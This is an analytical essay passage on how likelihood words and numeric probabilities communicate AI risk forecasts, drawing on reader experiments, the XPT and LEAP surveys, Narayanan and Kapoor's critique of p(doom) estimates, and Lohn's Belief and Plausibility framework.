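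Suppose the break-in does count. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent on the yardstick, and at the midpoint of 30 percent the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49, which is poor. But events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten, and a rival who had said 60 percent would have gained only a little credibility, having given the outcome just twice the NCSC's probability. Only a run of judgments could discredit the agency's use of the word. If eight out of ten independent "unlikely" events happened, the analysts would be hard to defend, since even at 35 percent each, the chance of at least eight is about 0.5 percent. The two NCSC assessments contain only one "unlikely" judgment each, so nobody can yet say whether the agency uses the term well. A long enough record could show that it doesn't, which is the advantage of "unlikely" over "could".

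The wording around the judgment may have done more harm than the judgment did. Right after "unlikely", the NCSC wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no likelihood term. A company that remembered the second sentence would have planned only for human attackers, although looking up the range for "unlikely" would have shown about a one-in-three chance of something else.

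### "Plausible" and "may"

The two main international assessments of AI use looser language. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other is by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which he co-chairs.

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and call them all "plausible". In the first, progress halts soon after 2025. In the second, it slows, and AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, it continues, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work.

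If the four scenarios cover every case, their probabilities add up to 100 percent, so at least one has a probability of 25 percent or less and at least one 25 percent or more. "Plausible" could therefore mean 5 percent for one scenario and 60 percent for another, and a government deciding what to prepare for would want to know which. Forecasters also can't use the word to show how new evidence changes an estimate. Bengio and colleagues reported a score of about 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A few months later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the best score at 88 percent. That is strong evidence against a halt in 2025, but a reader of the first document can't tell what probability "plausible" had meant for a halt.

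Their report does contain numbers from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), such as the median expert forecast that AI will use 7.4 percent of US electricity by the end of 2030. This is a forecast of a quantity, not the probability of a disaster. The executive summary describes the dangers with words such as "could" and "may". The glossary defines "risk" and "probabilistic" but not "likely" or "plausible".

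The UN panel's report, published in July 2026, is vaguer about the worst outcomes. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The same page says that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits". The panel uses "may lead to" for both, though it surely doesn't think they are equally probable, and the table of contents lists no glossary or annex that would distinguish the two uses. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Someone could agree with that whether they put the risk at 0.01 percent or 50 percent.

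The panel's use of "may" has a reasonable defense. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds the analyst can't estimate, and 40 scientists from every region of the world may well be unable to agree on the odds of catastrophe. But in that case the panel could have told readers that its members couldn't agree, or published the range of their estimates. Without either, an agreed phrase may hide wide disagreement, as "serious possibility" did.

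### Whether readers follow the table

Friedman found that forecasters in general lost very little accuracy when using the ICD 203 ranges, but this result rests on the assumption that readers know the table. Experiments suggest that most readers don't use the table even when they have just seen it.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada on NATO's scale, where "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40. Participants looked at the scale and then read an invented intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive or that half would die. A second group read the same sentence with the range added after the word, and a third saw only the range. All participants then estimated the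 probability the analyst had in mind. The results below are for the 902 people who saw the full scale.

| What the assessment gave | Best estimate fell in the official range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range alone | 69% | 6% |

In the group that saw only the word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent, so the typical reader did not distinguish between them. Participants could reopen the scale before answering, and about half did. Reopening it helped those who saw only the word, but they still did worse than people who had the range in front of them. Removing the percentages from the scale made little difference, lowering agreement on only one of three measures.

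The scenario may exaggerate the problem. Some people may have answered "half" because it was the only figure in "it is likely that half of these civilians will die". Participants were also members of the public, not officials who read such assessments every week. But studies with quite different sentences had similar results. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave people statements from IPCC reports. Readers who had the percentages beside the words came closer to the intended meaning than readers who could consult a separate table, and Budescu's team later repeated the result in 24 countries and 17 languages. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found the same for the US intelligence scale in 2019, filling the gap that Ho and colleagues had noted four years earlier.

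The 2024 proposal's author reached a similar conclusion without citing these studies, and suggested putting the figure in parentheses after the word, as in "likely (75%)". This is the best version of the case for defined words, because it adds only a few characters and readers don't have to look up a table. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words altogether, since readers did just as well with the range alone. They also point out that a range after a word is easy to misread. In "likely (60–90%)", the figures define the word, but a reader may take them for the analyst's own margin of error. A single figure avoids this problem, as does a range the analyst has chosen for the specific event.

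Mandel and Irwin also answer the argument that words are easier for people who struggle with numbers. Participants with weaker numeracy followed the scale less well. Earlier research found that writers tend to prefer words while readers prefer numbers, which suggests that words mainly suit writers. Mandel and Irwin concede that a published list can steer writers away from the vaguest expressions, but only if the list leaves them out. They call the yardstick's "realistic possibility" especially vague.

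Language models now draft and summarize many such texts, and they may not interpret likelihood words according to the published ranges. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* reports a study in which older models differed from people on 13 of 17 likelihood phrases. People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4's estimate was closer to four-fifths.

### Putting the AI forecasts into words

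The forecasts from FRI's two surveys, XPT and LEAP, show how words with defined ranges would affect the debate over catastrophe. In the table, "major harm" refers to an event in LEAP that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

| Median forecast | Figure | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm by 2050, LEAP superforecasters | 70% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
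| Major harm by 2050, LEAP experts | 62% | Likely | Likely | More likely than not |
| Major harm by 2050, LEAP public | 35% | Unlikely | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| Extinction by 2100, XPT AI experts | 3% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
| Over 10% of people die by 2030, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
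| Extinction by 2100, XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Over 10% of people die by 2030, LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |

The words work fairly well in the top half of the table. Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates, the public gave lower ones, and little would change if a minister read "likely" instead of 62 or 70 percent.

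In the bottom half of the scale, the terms mostly fail to distinguish between forecasts that people argue about. XPT's AI experts thought extinction about eight times as probable as its superforecasters did, but both forecasts count as a "remote chance" on the yardstick. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, this means at least 8 million expected deaths under rapid progress and at least 640,000 under slow progress. Yet the yardstick and the IPCC scale each have one term for both forecasts, and ICD 203 has a term only for the higher one.

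Adding more terms for probabilities below 1 percent could confuse readers. Kent and Foster had already given up on a longer list, and few people today could say whether "exceptionally unlikely" is more or less probable than "extraordinarily unlikely". The 2024 proposal anticipates this difficulty and describes giving the numbers as increasingly important for risks this extreme.

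## The case against a single probability

Stating a probability helps only if the estimate is reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a reliable estimate for human extinction caused by AI. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise and welcome forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, but they object to governments acting on the extinction figures. They argue that a state must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, would have to explain why they should accept a definite loss to reduce a speculative risk.

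### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the "reference class". Choosing the class always takes judgment, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. The choice matters more in world politics, where, as Tetlock has pointed out, a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two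 questions.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, drawing on Alan Hájek's view that a probability always depends on how someone describes the event. Hájek's example is the chance that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. This sensibly explains what a probability means, but it won't help a minister much. The record is reassuring if AI is "a new technology", since no technology has yet wiped out humanity, but much worse if AI is "a more intelligent species".

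Forecasters can sometimes deduce a risk from theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but that assumption is shaky, and the estimate has no bearing on loss of control.

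That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants' written reasons included few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster. Four months of discussion did little to bring the two sides closer together, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

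Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Considering only one side is a poor way to judge whether the estimates are inflated, though the rule may be fair in politics. Superforecasters have since been found to have underestimated AI progress, so at least one error was in the opposite direction.

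### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions is enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't justify an estimate of the risk of AI extinction. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could build a useful record on rare events.

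Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better score with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

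Their footnote shows that these figures are only orders of magnitude. If q is G's minimum, here 0.01, then F's average advantage per forecast is on the order of q² for the logarithmic score and q³ for the Brier score, while the scores vary far more from one event to the next. The number of forecasts needed therefore grows as 1/q⁴ and 1/q⁶, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. With the constants that the footnote drops, the totals are about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

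But the totals are this large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so the luck of getting easy or hard ones swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability p is at least 1 percent, and most of the luck cancels out. F's average advantage in logarithmic score is then

∫₀^q [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] dp ≈ q²/4 = 0.000025 per question.

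The variance of the difference is also about q²/4. For a 95 percent chance of being ahead after N questions, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

N × q²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × q²/4), so N ≈ 10.8/q² ≈ 108,000.

| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants restored | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
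| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

Even 81,000 questions is too many for an ordinary tournament, since IARPA's had 380 in the data that Friedman and colleagues used. However, only the one question in a hundred with a true probability below 1 percent helps distinguish F from G, so a test made up entirely of such questions would need about 1,100. Larger errors would take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of overestimate "empirically undetectable".

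Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, has suggested testing people on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. He hopes this will show how best to ask about extinction (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Such tests could identify people who can't tell 1 percent from one in a million. But nobody knows whether skill at estimating lightning deaths carries over to AI. This is the reference class problem again, and it is a much stronger objection than the one based on the arithmetic of scoring.

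Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because giving 0 percent to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. Another footnote describes the incentive more exactly, as one to report the average of the probabilities a forecaster considers credible. Someone who finds one in a million and 1 percent equally credible should say about 0.5 percent. That is the right number for calculating expected losses, though it looks inflated beside the lower figure.

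### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The blogger Scott Alexander defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Some critics say that anyone who gives a probability for a poorly understood event is claiming knowledge nobody has. Alexander answers with three cases: a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The right probability of heads is 50 percent in each case, although the amount of knowledge differs enormously. A probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

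Alexander also explains why a 17 percent chance of a president being impeached is useful when it comes from Samotsvety, a well-calibrated forecasting team. Other good forecasters reach similar figures, the estimate changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would make better decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this defense and say their objection is about evidence, not principle. Alexander's tests support their case, because nobody can check the calibration of extinction forecasts, careful forecasters disagree by a factor of 250, and even answers to FRI's best "cruxes" would probably narrow the gap very little. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

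Alexander's argument is weaker where he claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. He thinks people who find this absurd are relying on things they do know, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But 50 percent comes from counting two outcomes. If the outcomes are extinction, a collapse that some people survive, and neither, the same reasoning gives extinction a probability of one third, so complete ignorance doesn't determine a single number.

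A different reply is that policymakers rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that people who make decisions are "implicitly making and relying on forecasts". Suppose a government rejects a $10 billion program that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as though the disaster has less than a 0.1 percent chance of happening. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that probabilities for unique and distant events can inform policy, alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions.

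Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That doesn't settle the harder cases, which are policies worth adopting only if the risk is above some level. A government that rejects all of these is assuming that the risk is below that level. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a probability judgment, and they don't define "likely". One reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. Still, the fact that every decision implies a probability doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. The $10 billion example gives a threshold, but the government still has to decide which side of it the risk is on.

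Another reader argued that AI risk has no baseline that excludes prevention, a problem more data wouldn't solve. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies work on control as a matter of course because they need their products to do what customers want. A p(doom) given alone therefore doesn't show how much prevention the forecaster assumed. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the assumption, as the MIT study did when it asked about a world where organizations and governments continued as they were.

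### Numbers also depend on wording

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of Khan's. People evidently attach very different meanings to numbers as well as to words, at least when the numbers are unfamiliar.

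FRI's survey of the public shows how large the effect can be. FRI recruited several hundred people online to answer some of the XPT's questions twice. The first time, they gave percentages. The second time, they saw about ten examples of known odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the blank in "1 in X".

| Median public forecast by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Ratio |
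|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The survey introduced the examples and the change to odds at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Karger thinks many people don't know the difference between 2 percent and one in 300,000, in which case the examples may have helped. But when FRI removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest of those that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and used whatever number seemed to express it.

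These results are a good reason to ignore both the public's original 5 percent and the 1 in 15 million. They are weaker evidence against the expert figures, because people who have thought about AI risk for years should be harder to sway with a list of examples. FRI hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in September 2024. If their answers fell by a factor even a hundredth as large as the public's, the new medians would be thousands of times lower than the XPT medians, and nobody could say which were wrong.

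Experts can also misread a question, or others can misreport their answers. In its first LEAP report, in November 2025, FRI said that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 25 percent, and so should someone who saw a 25 percent chance of rapid progress and expected the panel to be unanimous.

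FRI corrected the report, which now gives 23 percent as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". FRI had worded the question this way so that it could score the answers in 2030. The mistake affected one of 18 questions and none of LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. But combining those forecasts into a single probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is, and the answers to this question don't provide that.

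### Belief and Plausibility

Alexander thinks people who want to know how much evidence lies behind a probability should ask. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants them to ask every time and get the answer in numbers. His *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) starts with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and has to estimate the chance of rolling a star without knowing what is on the other three.

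Three of the six sides are visible, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief, or the evidence for a star, is 1/6. Four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance about the hidden sides. Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance matters far more in AI risk than randomness does.

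Lohn then writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is p = C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
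| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with very little evidence | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Skeptics, one possible reading | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group, one possible reading | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The two experts who say 25 percent would give a policymaker very different advice, because one has strong evidence that a catastrophe probably won't happen and the other knows almost nothing. The last two rows apply the method to the skeptics and the concerned participants whom FRI brought together. The two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know.

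Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility. The groups' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed, since the concerned participants thought past extinctions of less intelligent species were evidence for catastrophe. The example also depends heavily on the formula for p. Another common way to turn such triplets into probabilities is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. That rule gives 25 percent for the skeptics and 50 percent for the concerned group, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes twofold. Lohn's formula is also undefined for complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], where it divides zero by zero.

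Combining several experts' estimates causes more trouble. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, and asks what to do with the rest of each expert's certainty. If it all goes to there being no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty of catastrophe meets the other's certainty of safety. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

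| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
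| As above, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Two simple opinions can produce a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent and a Plausibility from 4.2 to 100 percent, depending on the analyst's choices. Lohn calls this "an important shortcoming" and acknowledges the rules sometimes produce paradoxes. AI experts have mostly read the same papers and talked to one another, so rules that assume independent evidence will often be wrong for combining their opinions.

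Getting good numbers out of experts is no easier with Belief and Plausibility than with a single probability. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, "are both attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. Experts are also harder to hold accountable. One who reports a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent will look equally right whether or not the catastrophe happens, which was Tetlock's complaint about "could". A minister who hears that a catastrophe is "99.7 percent plausible" may well think it is almost certain, given how few of Mandel and Irwin's readers followed a definition they had just seen.

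Lohn's practical advice is more modest and avoids most of these problems. He says policymakers should keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in words, without a rule for combining triplets.

ICD 203's separate statement of confidence is already close to Lohn's triplet, in which the third number represents ignorance. A fair coin is [0.5, 0.5, 0], while [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] expresses the same likelihood with very low confidence. Lohn's triplet quantifies the ignorance, while the directive asks analysts to explain its causes, which is probably more useful to someone deciding what to investigate next. The directive's approach could also accommodate much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. They cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's work on confidence, and say that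 AI extinction forecasts lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. An intelligence analyst could report such a forecast with "low confidence", though Narayanan and Kapoor would still worry that policymakers would remember the number and forget the caveat.

The resemblance seems to be a coincidence. Lohn's brief does not cite ICD 203 or Kent in its text or its 23 endnotes, and its method comes from Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) and from engineering risk analysis. The brief and ICD 203 also use "confidence" differently. Lohn uses it for the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, so "low confidence in catastrophe" means there is little evidence for one. An analyst trained on ICD 203 would take the phrase to mean that a forecast of catastrophe rests on weak evidence.
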